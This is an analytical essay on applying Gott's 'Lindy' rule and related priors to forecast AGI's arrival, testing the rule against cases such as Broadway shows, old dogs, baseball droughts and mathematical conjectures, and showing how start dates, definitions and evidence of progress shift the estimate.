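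Knowing of no time scale is a demanding condition for AGI. Someone who met it in 1957, a year after the Dartmouth workshop, would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 1958. Anyone who finds this absurd believes that building AGI had to take longer than a year or two, and so already has a time scale in mind. Davidson's starting chance of 1 in 300 avoids the problem. If each calendar year counts as one trial, his prior gives a median further wait of roughly 360 years after 64 years of failure. With a starting chance that low, 64 failures are unsurprising, and the time already waited makes little difference to the forecast.

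A shorter time scale brings the estimated date of AGI forward. Caves suggests that the relevant time scale for human institutions is a generation, about thirty years, because their managers and supporters change over that time. For the journal *Nature*, he also tried a time scale of sixty years, with a hazard rate that falls with age more slowly than under Gott's rule. This lowered the chance that *Nature* would publish for another 123 years after 1993 from 50% under Gott's rule to about 31%. The same formula with a time scale of thirty years gives a median further wait for AGI of about 35 years. This is only an illustration, since a generation may have little to do with how long it takes to solve a research problem.

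The field's growth provides a better-founded time scale, such as the roughly eight years it takes for the number of AI papers to double. A forecaster who thinks this growth affects when AGI will arrive has a reason to reject the calendar version of the rule, under the condition that both Caves and the rule's defenders accept.

Rejecting that version does not by itself make AGI more likely to come soon. The forecaster still has to estimate how much work AGI will take, and Caves's argument doesn't help with that. He thinks refining a prior usually matters less than observing the thing itself. For an established play or magazine, he would look at attendance, subscriptions and the balance sheet before considering its age. The equivalent for AGI is evidence of what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving.

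## How such forecasts have done in other fields

Gott regards his formula as a hypothesis that results can refute, and since 1993 he and others have compared its forecasts with what happened. Most of these comparisons check the 95% interval, from 1/39 to 39 times the present age, over a large group of things of different ages. Forecasting AGI also requires good probabilities for a single wait whose age, about seventy years, is already known. The rule has done worse in the few tests that bear on this.

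### Gott's own tests

On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his article, Gott looked up the Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in The New Yorker and phoned each theatre to ask when its show had opened, according to his account quoted on the blog Farnam Street. By 2016, 42 of the 44 shows had closed, and Ord reports that all 42 closed within the predicted interval. If each forecast had a 95% chance of being right, all 42 would be right about 12% of the time, so the result is consistent with the claimed 95% accuracy.

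The table lists six of the shows that Gott has used as examples. The last column gives the chance, under his rule, that each show would run at least as long as it did.

| Show | Days open on 27 May 1993 | Further days it ran | Further run as a multiple of age | Chance of running that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marisol | 7 | 10 | 1.4 | 41% |
| Kiss of the Spider Woman | 24 | 765 | 32 | 3% |
| Oleanna | 226 | 234 | 1.0 | 49% |
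| The Will Rogers Follies | 757 | 101 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Miss Saigon | 777 | 2,803 | 3.6 | 22% |
| Cats | 3,885 | 2,663 | 0.7 | 59% |

The intervals were very wide. For Cats, Farnam Street gives a range of 100 days to 414 years. Someone who ignored the shows' ages and forecast that each would run for another one week to thirty years would also have been right about all six. That interval has about the same relative width as Gott's, so the perfect score does not show that a show's age helps to predict the rest of its run.

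Gott's largest test covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day in 1993. In his 2007 paper, he counted 295 forecasts as right and 17 as wrong, a success rate of 94.6%, with one still undecided. The count assumes that nobody stays in office past the age of 100. He also used worldwide life tables to calculate that the interval would be right for 96% of the people alive in 1993. The failures are mostly among the very young and the very old. For somebody who lives to eighty, the interval is wrong during the first and last two years of life.

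In September 1993 the mathematicians Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please applied the formula to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. They gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 4.3 months and 546 years longer, and it lost office about three and a half years later. Anyone who knew that the law required an election by 1997 could have predicted when the government was most likely to fall.

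Several forecasts that Gott lists as successes have only passed their lower limit. He gave Canada, then 126 years old, between 3 and 4,914 more years, and human spaceflight, then 32 years old, between 10 months and 1,248 years. For The Wall Street Journal he forecast how long 14 famous things would last, including Stonehenge, Microsoft and Oxford University, and all 14 still existed when he wrote in 2007. The rule gives everything a 97.5% chance of outliving its lower limit, and almost any other theory would also have predicted that these things would last that long.

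Some successful forecasts became public only after the event. Glanz reports that Gott visited the Soviet Union in 1977, took its age as 55 years, and predicted that it would last between another 17 months and another 2,145 years. It fell 14 years later. His forecast for the Berlin Wall was also published only after the Wall fell. Readers would probably never have heard of either forecast if it had failed.

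### Why a count taken on one day comes out near 95%

Gott's interval is wrong only during the first and last 2.5% of a show's run, so it is right for about 95% of the shows running on an ordinary day. As with the rule's median, this holds whether shows tend to fail early, fail late or close at a constant rate. The interval is also right for 96% of people, even though human lifespans show the reverse of the Lindy effect.

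This kind of test can fail only if the date is special for the things on the list. If Gott's article had appeared two days after Bill Clinton's inauguration, the rule would have given Clinton at most 78 more days in office. If New York theatres open a large share of their shows in spring, a list made in late May would contain too many new shows.

Some of the cases are also less independent than they look. Gott counts the Democrats' control of the House of Representatives and of the Senate as two successes, but they lost both on the same day, 586 days after his article. They had held the House for 38 years when the article appeared, and the rule gave only a 4% chance that they would lose it so soon.

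A LessWrong post, *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, tests the doubling rule on a single technology, the wooden carts that let bathers change in privacy on the beach. Bathing machines appear in an engraving of 1735 and had almost gone out of use by the early 1920s, a lifespan of about 185 years. For each year of that period, the post estimates the total lifespan as twice the current age, and counts the estimate as correct if it is within 25% of the true lifespan. The estimates were correct only from 1805 to 1851, a quarter of the period. Multiplying the current age by 1.25 worked best, giving correct estimates 40% of the time.

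These percentages would be the same for anything that ends, not just bathing machines. Twice the age is within 25% of the total lifespan whenever the thing is between three eighths and five eighths of the way through its life. That range is a quarter of any lifespan, so the score is a quarter. The 40% for the other multiple is just as general. A test of whether age predicts anything has to look at things of a particular age or compare the rule with a rival forecast.

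### The bet on six old dogs

Caves asked how such forecasts do for things of a particular age. In late 1999 he e-mailed the faculty, staff and graduate students of his physics department and collected information on 24 pet dogs. A notary certified the list of names, birth dates, breeds and caretakers, and Caves put it in his personnel file.

Under Gott's rule, each dog had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered Gott a bet on each. Gott would collect $2,000 if the dog reached twice its age and pay $1,000 if it didn't. If the 50% figure was correct, Gott could expect to make $3,000, with an 11% chance of losing money overall.

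Gott turned down Caves's bet. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets" and reports his view that Caves had biased the bet by choosing the old dogs. Gott said the theory works for a dog picked at random from the list, and he expected the 95% interval to be right for about 95% of the 24 dogs. Caves replied that Gott's refusal showed he did not believe his own predictions.

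Gott's forecast for the full list was almost certain to succeed because his intervals were so wide. For a five-year-old dog, the interval runs from 47 days to 195 years. In April 2000 Gott checked that all 24 dogs were still alive and so had passed their lower limits. He noted that the oldest dog on record had lived 29.4 years, so only the two puppies on the list, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits, and he expected at least 22 successes out of 24.

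In May and June 2008 Caves contacted the owners of the six old dogs and learned that all had died. Even the youngest would have had to live until the end of 2009 to reach twice its age, so he would have won $6,000. Under the rule, this result had a probability of one in 64, though a vet would have thought it nearly certain.

The bet proves less than Caves claims, because typical lifespans for dogs are well known, and Gott had always said that such data give better forecasts. It does show that the rule is misleading when people can tell that a thing is old for its kind. Nobody knows whether seventy years is a long or short time to have waited for something like AGI. The closest evidence comes from other goals that people failed to meet for a long time.

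### Waiting for a title

Three recorded forecasts used the rule to predict events that had not yet happened. Gott made two of them, in 1996 for a Chicago White Sox title and in 1999 for a record fall in the Dow Jones index. The third concerns the Chicago Cubs, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1908. In June 2008, Caves calculated that the rule implied a 95% chance that their next title would come more than three years later but before 5868, and an even chance that they would go another 99 years without one. The Cubs won in 2016.

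| Event | Age of the wait at the forecast | Median further wait | Actual further wait | Chance, under the rule, of its ending by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Sox title | 79 years | 79 years | 9 years | 10% |
| Record fall in the Dow | 723 days | 723 days | 177 days | 20% |
| Cubs title | 99 years | 99 years | 9 years | 8% |

All three events fell inside the 95% interval but came much earlier than the median. If the rule were right and the cases were a fair sample, all three waits would end this early less than 1% of the time.

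In each case there was a simple reason to expect a shorter wait. The Dow's record fall was measured in points, and the index had risen a good deal since the last record, so a drop of the same percentage was worth more points. In baseball, Caves compared the rule with the assumption that each of the 30 major-league clubs has the same chance of winning every year. Both Chicago clubs needed nine seasons to win, and on that assumption a given club has a 26% chance of winning at least once in nine seasons.

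The two forecasts can also be compared by the probability each gave to the exact year of the win. Under Gott's rule, the chance that the White Sox would win for the first time in the ninth season was 79/87 − 79/88, or 1.0%. With equal chances it was (29/30)⁸ × 1/30, or 2.5%, which favours equal chances by a factor of about 2.5. For the Cubs, Gott's rule gave 0.9%, and the factor is about 3. Multiplying the two factors gives a combined factor of a little over seven in favour of equal chances.

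That is modest evidence, and the way people picked the clubs weakens it further. Glanz, a White Sox fan, asked about his own club because its drought was so long. Caves chose the Cubs to argue against Gott, when their drought was even longer and they had the best record in North American baseball. Both clubs had some of the longest droughts in the league, just as the six dogs were old, and if clubs are roughly equal, doubling a drought's age overshoots most for the longest droughts. Caves was also lucky, because even if all clubs had equal chances, the probability that both would win within nine seasons was only about 7%.

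Giving every club an equal chance is not the right model either, as Caves says. It puts the chance of a 99-year drought at 3.5%, and the figure would be lower still with the right number of clubs, since the major leagues had only 16 until 1961. So the Cubs had probably been worse than average for much of the century. A forecaster has to judge how long such a weakness lasts, which Caves argues depends on things that change within a few decades at most, such as the players and the owners. Glanz quotes him as saying that even if the White Sox were "wretched" for ten or twenty years, it would be a mistake to expect the same for 3,000.

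A fairer test would apply the rule to all 30 clubs on one day. That would include recent winners, for whom the rule errs in the opposite direction and forecasts the next title too soon. It gives a club that won its last title one year ago an even chance of winning another within a year, but the chance is only one in thirty if the clubs are equal.

### Waiting for a proof

Mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved, offer many more cases. The wait for a proof starts when somebody states the conjecture and ends when somebody proves it. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) looked for the distribution of waiting times that best explains a database of conjectures.

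The study simulated catalogues of conjectures and compared them with the real one. It assumed that the number of new conjectures grows roughly exponentially, because the number of mathematicians does, and drew each conjecture's waiting time from one of four families of distribution. The simplest, the exponential, fitted best, with a rate of 0.01 a year. Most conjectures in the database therefore show no Lindy effect and behave roughly as if each had a 1% chance of being proved every year, however long it has been open.

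With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the median further wait is always 69 years. The table compares this with Gott's rule.

| Age of the open conjecture | Median further wait, Gott's rule | Median further wait, constant 1% | Proof within ten years, Gott's rule | Proof within ten years, constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 69 years | 50% | 9.5% |
| 70 years | 70 years | 69 years | 12.5% | 9.5% |
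| 300 years | 300 years | 69 years | 3.2% | 9.5% |

The rule's median and the median for a conjecture agree almost exactly after a wait of seventy years, the length of the wait for AGI so far. This is a coincidence. After another ten years without success, the rule's median would be 80 years away, while the median for a conjecture would still be 69. If AGI were a typical conjecture, the rule's forecast of about 2096 would be a fair one to make in 2026, but the reasoning behind it would be wrong. Each year without AGI would move the forecast date one year later, instead of the two years the rule implies.

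The constant rate is somewhat surprising, because conjectures differ greatly in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard cases would normally produce a falling hazard. One explanation is that a catalogue mostly lists well-known conjectures, and a conjecture proved within a month rarely becomes well known. Leaving out these quick successes would hide a high early hazard. Another is that mathematicians gain new tools that make a conjecture easier to prove over time, which would offset the effect of the mixture. The fit alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the study describes the fit only as approximate.

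Conjectures also show a weakness in the snapshot test. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of new conjectures grows by 1% a year and that each open one has a 1% chance of being proved each year. The number of open conjectures then falls by about 2% for each extra year of age, 1% because fewer were stated in earlier years and 1% because some have been proved. Their further waits tend to be longer than their ages, because only proofs end the waits, at 1% a year. The chance that an open conjecture will wait longer than it already has is therefore 2/(2+1), or two thirds, while the rule gives one half. The 95% interval would still be right about 94% of the time, because it is so wide that an error large enough to move the median a long way barely affects how often it is right.

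### Whether the risk of ending falls with age

Researchers have measured whether several populations show the Lindy effect in its broad sense, and the answer varies with the population.

The newest evidence comes from *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026), which studied how long facts last in knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as a patient and a treatment. A fact's life ends when a meaningfully different value replaces it. For example, a later reading of 145/95 ends the life of a 120/80 blood pressure reading, but a second 120/80 confirms it. Karhade sorted the facts into groups by how often people record them and how much they change, and fitted a Weibull distribution to each group. In that distribution the hazard changes as a power of age. It falls with age if a number called the shape is below 1, stays constant if the shape is 1, and rises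 if it is above 1.

The shape was below 1, meaning the hazard fell over time, for every group of facts from 107 Wikipedia articles and for nine of ten groups from the records of 1,163 patients. The hazard rose for the tenth group, chemotherapy drugs, which would be explained by doctors usually planning chemotherapy as a course with an end. The patient results are weaker evidence than the Wikipedia ones because a simulator produced the records, so they reflect how its designers thought medical histories unfold. A falling hazard within a group may come partly from mixing stable facts with unstable ones.

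Karhade also tested a retrieval system that discounts all facts for age at the same rate, and it performed 18 times worse than a system that ignored age. A five-year-old record of a genetic mutation is still true, while a reading from an intensive care unit may be out of date within hours, so no single rate can suit both.

Species also differ in how their risk of death changes with age. Ecologists plot the logarithm of the number of survivors against age, so that a constant risk of death appears as a straight line. Ord notes that the species whose risk falls with age include many that produce a large number of offspring and give them little care.

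| What lasts | What ends it | How the risk of ending changes with age |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in Wikipedia articles | A different value replaces them | Falls |
| Facts in simulated patient records | A different value replaces them | Falls, except for chemotherapy drugs |
| Many insects, rodents, frogs and grasses | Death | Falls for much of life |
| Mathematical conjectures | Proof | About constant |
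| Mammal species | Extinction | Constant |
| People | Death | Rises after infancy |

Gott quotes a study of 2,256 world leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already in power was the most reliable predictor they examined of how long a leader would stay. The passage he quotes doesn't give the size of the effect, so it supports using time elapsed as evidence but not his particular formula.

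None of the populations in the table clearly follows Gott's rule, which requires a hazard of exactly 1/t. A falling hazard is a much weaker condition, and the conjectures, the only goals in the table, do not meet even that.

### Scoring the rule against people who know more

Gott has compared his formula with informed forecasts in at least two cases, and both show that a 95% interval can be correct and still obscure a lot. In the first, he gave three intervals for how much longer President Clinton, who had served 127 days when the *Nature* article appeared, would remain in office.

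| Basis of the forecast | 95% interval, in days | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton's 127 days in office | 3 to 4,953 | 1,521 |
| How long earlier presidents served | 72 to 4,295 | 60 |
| The constitution, and the chances of death, resignation, removal and re-election | 226 to 2,796 | 12 |

Clinton left after 2,795 days, one day inside the narrowest interval, so all three intervals were right. Gott compares them to two X-ray telescopes that both correctly locate the same source, one within a large patch of sky and the other within a small one.

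The comparison holds for the intervals, but Gott's rule also gives probabilities for the outcomes inside them. On 27 May 1993, when Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him a 50% chance of leaving office by 1 October of that year and only a 9% chance of finishing his first term. Of the 40 earlier presidents who had lasted 127 days, only James Garfield was out of office within another 127, a rate of 2.5%.

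The second comparison is between Gott's estimate for the human species and the record of other mammals. Mammal species last two million years on average and die out at a constant rate, from which Gott calculates a 95% interval of 50,000 to 7.4 million more years for a typical species. His own rule gives humans 5,100 to 7.8 million, and he calls the similarity sobering. The intervals are similar mainly in their upper limits. The constant rate gives a median of about 1.4 million years and a 2.5% chance of extinction within 50,000 years, while Gott's rule gives a median of 200,000 years and a 20% chance.

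A proper test would have to start with a list of cases drawn up on a single day, without regard to their age or fame. People who know each case, and someone who knows only the ages, would then each write down a full set of probabilities for how long the wait will be. The scorer would multiply the probabilities that each side gave to what happened, as in the baseball comparison, and would report young and old cases separately so that opposite errors could not cancel. For cases still open at the end, the scorer would use the probability each side gave to a wait at least that long. A few cases could be enough. If the informed side kept the average advantage that equal chances had in the baseball cases, about 2.7 to one, five independent cases would favour it by more than a hundred to one.

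The list would be harder to make for unmet goals because it would have to include projects that people abandoned. A list of achievements drawn up afterwards includes only waits that ended in success, so it makes success look quicker and surer than it was. Many of the relevant waits also last for decades, so a contest that started today would take too long to be useful. Researchers would have to use what informed people published at the time to reconstruct their expectations, as Muehlhauser did for AI.

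## Whether waiting for AGI resembles the cases the rules were made for

The Berlin Wall was an easier case for Gott's rule than the wait for AGI is. Everyone knew when the Wall went up and could see when it came down. It could end in only one way, and Gott visited it at no special moment. People disagree about when the wait for AGI began and whether it is already over. The wait could also end without AGI, if researchers give up or governments stop them. And people may be asking about AGI in 2026 because something unusual is happening.

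### When the wait began

Every date in the forecast depends on the year the forecaster counts from. The table applies Gott's rule at the end of 2026 to five possible starting years.

| Start | Reason for starting there | Age | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the neuron, the ancestor of today's neural networks | 83 years | 2109 | 10.8% |
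| 1950 | Alan Turing asked in print whether machines can think, and proposed a test | 76 years | 2102 | 11.6% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop founded the field | 70 years | 2096 | 12.5% |
| 2012 | A neural network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 years | 2040 | 42% |
| 2017 | Google researchers published the transformer | 9 years | 2035 | 53% |

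The three early start dates give almost the same forecast. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 brings the median arrival date forward by 56 years and more than triples the chance of AGI within ten years.

Epoch AI notes that 1956 is usually chosen as the start date because hardly anyone had seriously tried to build AGI before then. The same reasoning can support 2012. If AGI requires large neural networks, and computers were too slow to train them well until about then, earlier failures with other methods are weak evidence of how hard AGI is to build.

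Forecasters choose a late start with hindsight, once they know which approach took off. Someone in 1985 could have made a similar case for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) describes how these had begun to save companies money, and how Japan announced a ten-year plan in 1981 to build intelligent computers. Counting from 1981, the rule would have given that forecaster an even chance of AGI by 1989 and a 9% chance of it taking until the end of 2026 or longer. A forecaster in 2050 may think the 2012 start was just as arbitrary.

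Someone who can't decide between 1956 and 2012 as the starting year can give each half the weight. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 27%, and the median wait is about 31 years, the geometric mean of the 70 and 14 years elapsed so far.

The start date matters much less in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy than in Gott's rule. With Davidson's first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 2.6% counting from 1956 and 3.1% counting from 2017. Even with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, he found that moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 9% to 12%. Gott's rule is more sensitive because the time since the start date is its only information about how hard AGI is. Davidson also guesses the difficulty by choosing a first-year chance, and his forecast depends heavily on that guess. Counting from 1956, lowering the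 first-year chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 1%.

### Whether the wait is already over

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but would leave users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that AGI had arrived. It was the third time he had said so, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and nobody has shown that Astra can do that.

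AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Marcus made the same complaint about Huang. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he had already accused people who make such claims of confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his music playlists between services, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

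Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up a list of ten things that a well-educated adult can do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Few well-educated adults could write that screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the items describe superintelligence and that critics keep moving the goalposts. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

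A forecast based on the absence of AGI has to begin with the fact that AGI is absent. Anyone who agrees with Brockman has nothing left to forecast. Someone who is unsure can give AGI a probability w of having arrived already, and apply Gott's rule to the remainder:

P(AGI by Z years from now) = w + (1 − w) × Z/(70+Z).

The median wait is then 70 × (1 − 2w) years. If w is 10%, the median moves from 2096 to 2082 and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises from 12.5% to 21%. If w is 25%, the median is 2061 and the chance is 34%. A 10% chance that AGI is already here moves the median about as far as the choice between 1943 and 1956 as the starting year.

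Fixing a definition removes that doubt, but the rule then gives the same forecast for every definition that remains unmet. Davidson requires AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Alexander requires only enough intelligence for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If neither definition has been met and both waits began in 1956, the rule gives each a 12.5% chance of being met by 2036. But any system that meets Davidson's definition also meets Alexander's, so the two can have equal chances at every date only if both are first met on the same day, which nobody expects. A forecaster has to decide which definition to give the seventy-year median, and the rule provides no basis for choosing.

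A defender can reply that the forecast is too wide for the choice of definition to matter much. The middle half of its probability spans nearly two centuries, so a gap of ten or twenty years between when two definitions are met makes little difference. The rule is also compatible with an arrival in 2026, since at the end of 2015 it gave AGI a 16% chance of arriving within eleven years. This is a reasonable defence of the long-range forecast, but a forecast for the next few years depends mostly on the definition. In *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz says that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. That definition excludes Astra but could still be met very soon.

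### Endings other than success

A wait can also end because people stop trying, as Gott's White Sox forecast allowed. Gott feared that human spaceflight would lose its funding before anyone settled on another planet. He noted that ancient Egypt gave up building pyramids and China gave up its long voyages of exploration. He also recalled plans to land people on Mars by 1982, and then by 2019.

Gott estimated the chance of a settlement using an argument that did not depend on the age of the space programme. Everyone so far has been born on the first planet that humans have lived on, and if that is an ordinary position among all the planets humans will ever live on, there is a 50% chance of a second. The chance that the search for AGI succeeds also has to be estimated from something other than the seventy years it has lasted.

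Suppose that Gott's rule correctly describes when the search will end for any reason, and that a fixed share s of the possible endings are successes. The rest could be a loss of funding, a permanent ban, a catastrophe or a proof that AGI is impossible. Then

P(AGI within Z years) = s × Z/(70+Z).

| Share of endings that are AGI | AGI by the end of 2036 | AGI by the end of 2096 | Median date for AGI |
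|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 50% | 2096 |
| 90% | 11.3% | 45% | 2114 |
| 70% | 8.8% | 35% | 2201 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 25% | None |

If there is a 30% chance that the wait ends without AGI, the chance of AGI within ten years falls by less than four percentage points, but the median arrival date moves back by more than a century. If that chance is 50% or more, there is no date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived.

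This calculation assumes that bans and catastrophes become less likely every year, at the same pace as AGI. A forecaster might instead apply Gott's rule to AGI alone and add a constant risk, say 0.5% a year, that something else ends the search. The chance of AGI by 2036 then hardly changes, at 12.2%, but the chance that it ever arrives falls to about 61%. A constant risk mostly affects the distant future, where Gott's rule puts half the probability.

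A slowdown would delay AGI without ending the search. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used his second essay on pacing the development of the most advanced models to set out five things that AI legislation should include. If a law held research back for ten years, the count of years would keep growing, and a forecaster using the rule would mistake the delay for evidence that AGI is hard. Counting research effort instead avoids this error, because effort accumulates more slowly when research slows.

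Gott's rule implies that every wait eventually ends, so the possibility that AGI can't be built has to be treated separately. Davidson's central estimate started with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. In his calendar-year model, with a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, seventy years of failure raise that 10% only to about 12%, because the model already gave AGI a low chance of arriving in that time.

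### The same rule for the EmDrive

The commenter who asked Turchin about the EmDrive thruster also asked about seasteading, the building of permanent settlements at sea. The objection is that the rule proves too much, because it forecasts success for any goal with a starting date.

The comment's dates imply that the wait began in about 2001 for the EmDrive and 1981 for seasteading. At the end of 2026, the rule gives the EmDrive a 29% chance of success within ten years and seasteading 18%, compared with 12.5% for AGI. The EmDrive, which would violate the conservation of momentum, gets the highest chance only because it is the newest idea.

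Turchin responded by applying the rule only where people are clearly trying to build something physically possible. Davidson's comparison group is similarly limited to feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. This restriction admits AGI, because human brains show that matter can be generally intelligent, but excludes the EmDrive, because nothing comparable shows that a thruster can work without propellant.

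Filtering the goals this way uses facts other than their age, and a critic can fairly ask why the forecaster should stop at physical possibility. One answer is that people judge whether something is possible more reliably than how long it will take. That is probably true, but seasteading passes Turchin's test, because no law of physics forbids settlements at sea. The rule still gives seasteading a better chance than AGI, although seasteading has far less money and far fewer people behind it. Anyone who finds that ranking absurd already believes that effort matters, and so has a reason to prefer the version of the rule that counts effort.

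### Whether people ask at an ordinary moment

Gott advised against using his rule at weddings. He also ruled out using it to predict the future of the universe, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the universe began. A visit prompted by the end of something also breaks his condition. For example, a journalist who flew to Berlin in November 1989 to watch people break up the Wall should not have used the rule to give it an even chance of standing for another 28 years.

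People who ask about AGI may be in the journalist's position. A reader of Centauri Dreams (2012), a blog about interstellar travel, objected to Gott's spaceflight forecast, arguing that the chance of someone asking where we are in the timeline depends on the answer. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a parody on the website Gwern.net, makes a similar point. It counts 44 mentions of the doomsday argument in LessWrong's first 16 years and predicts that they will stop by about 2041. It then warns readers not to reply with a forecast about the parody itself, because the parody would have prompted the reply and its timing would not be random. A forecast made because OpenAI has just released Astra has the same problem.

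Suppose people make 40% of AGI forecasts in the last tenth of the wait, when success is near enough to see. By Gott's reasoning, someone making an AGI forecast then has a 40% chance of being in that last tenth. If the wait has already lasted seventy years, being in its last tenth would mean that AGI is less than eight years away. If forecasts were spread evenly over the wait, the chance of being in the last tenth would be 10%.

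Nobody can measure the 40% until AGI arrives, and many people have also asked about its arrival at times when it was still far off. If AGI arrives in 2100, the peak of hype that Muehlhauser dates from 1956 to 1973 will have fallen in the first eighth of the wait. Forecasts that cluster at peaks of excitement are not made at random moments, but this shifts the estimate towards an early date only if excitement tends to come near the end of the wait.

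The rule can go wrong even at an ordinary moment. Writing on Crooked Timber in 2007, the philosopher Brian Weatherson saw nothing special about that moment in the history of Australia having more than four million people, which had been true for over a century. The rule would give an even chance of the population falling to four million or fewer within about another century, although it was already over 20 million. Showing that 2026 is an ordinary year would therefore not be enough to justify the rule's forecast for AGI.

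In 1997 Gott anticipated the argument that space travel, genetic engineering and computers put us in an unusual position and might lead us to create intelligent machines. He answered that most people live in centuries when the population is high, and since people make discoveries, most people will live among many interesting ones. He also asked why, if a present discovery were about to give our lineage a billion-year future, he was not already one of that discovery's products, such as an intelligent machine.

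His question bears more on what would follow AGI than on when it will arrive. It counts against a future in which machines with experiences like ours vastly outnumber us, but only if you reject Olum's argument that a larger population also makes your own existence more likely. AGI could arrive next year without producing such a population. His remark about population even supports an earlier date, for the same reason that counting observers instead of years shortens the forecast for a trend.

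A more direct reply is that every generation since the 1950s has thought its moment special. Muehlhauser gives examples of people who had reasons to think so. In 1957 Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Some of his colleagues believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Danny Hillis found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in "explosive growth" in 1974, but a few years later he thought the problems were "looking more difficult".

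A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, but AGI did not follow. In September 2026 Brockman boasted of Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for themselves. ACS reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The chess players' mistake is a good reason to be cautious about treating any single test as the mark of general intelligence.

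Still, not every generation has believed that AGI was close. Experts said little about human-level AI for years after 1973, so today's claims are not just what experts always say. If a goal is ever met, some generation that believes it is close will be right, so how many earlier generations were wrong matters more than whether any were.

Laplace's rule of succession, with each boom counted as one attempt, roughly shows how much the number of past booms matters. After two booms without AGI, the chance that the present one ends in AGI is one in four. If the 1980s boom doesn't count, because it wasn't about general intelligence, the chance is one in three. Both figures come mostly from Laplace's starting assumption of even odds, since one or two failures are very little evidence. To improve on them, a forecaster has to compare what AI systems can do now with what they could do in the earlier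 booms.

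## How far evidence of progress should move the estimate

Gott's rule, counted in calendar years from 1956, gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. The figure does not reflect anything AI systems have done so far. A forecaster can account for their achievements by starting from this figure and revising it with Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply to odds. A 12.5% chance is odds of 1 to 7. The forecaster multiplies those odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 than if it arrives later.

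From starting odds of 1 to 7, evidence must multiply the odds by 7 to reach 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and by 63 to reach 90% (odds of 9 to 1). Other starting odds would require larger or smaller factors.

| Starting point | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Factor needed for 50% | Factor needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's method, 1 in 300 for the first year | 2.6% | 37 | 340 |
| Gott's rule, years since 1956 | 12.5% | 7 | 63 |
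| Gott's rule, years since 2012 | 42% | 1.4 | 13 |
| Gott's rule, counting AI papers | 57% | Already above | 7 |

The last two rows need less evidence because their estimates already take some into account. A forecaster who starts in 2012 does so because deep learning worked, and one who counts papers has already allowed for the field's growth. Neither can count those facts again as evidence of progress.

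### What the evidence has to rule out

How hard it is for evidence to reach a factor of 7 depends on how the probability of a later arrival is spread over time. Under the calendar rule, two thirds of the probability that AGI arrives after 2036 lies more than fifty years away. The factor therefore mostly compares AGI within ten years with AGI in the 2080s or beyond, and evidence can discredit those distant dates without showing that AGI is close.

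Suppose progress like that of recent years is equally likely whether AGI is less than ten years away or ten to twenty, half as likely if it is twenty to fifty years away, and a tenth as likely if it is more than fifty years away. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| AGI arrives | Chance under Gott's rule | Relative likelihood of the progress | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|---|
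| Within 10 years | 12.5% | 1 | 33% |
| In 10 to 20 years | 9.7% | 1 | 26% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 19.4% | 1/2 | 26% |
| After more than 50 years | 58.3% | 1/10 | 15% |

The Bayes factor is about 3.5. The chance of AGI within ten years rises to 33%, and the median date moves from 2096 to about 2043. Moderate evidence can bring the median forward by half a century because the rule puts so much of its probability on dates that the evidence makes unlikely.

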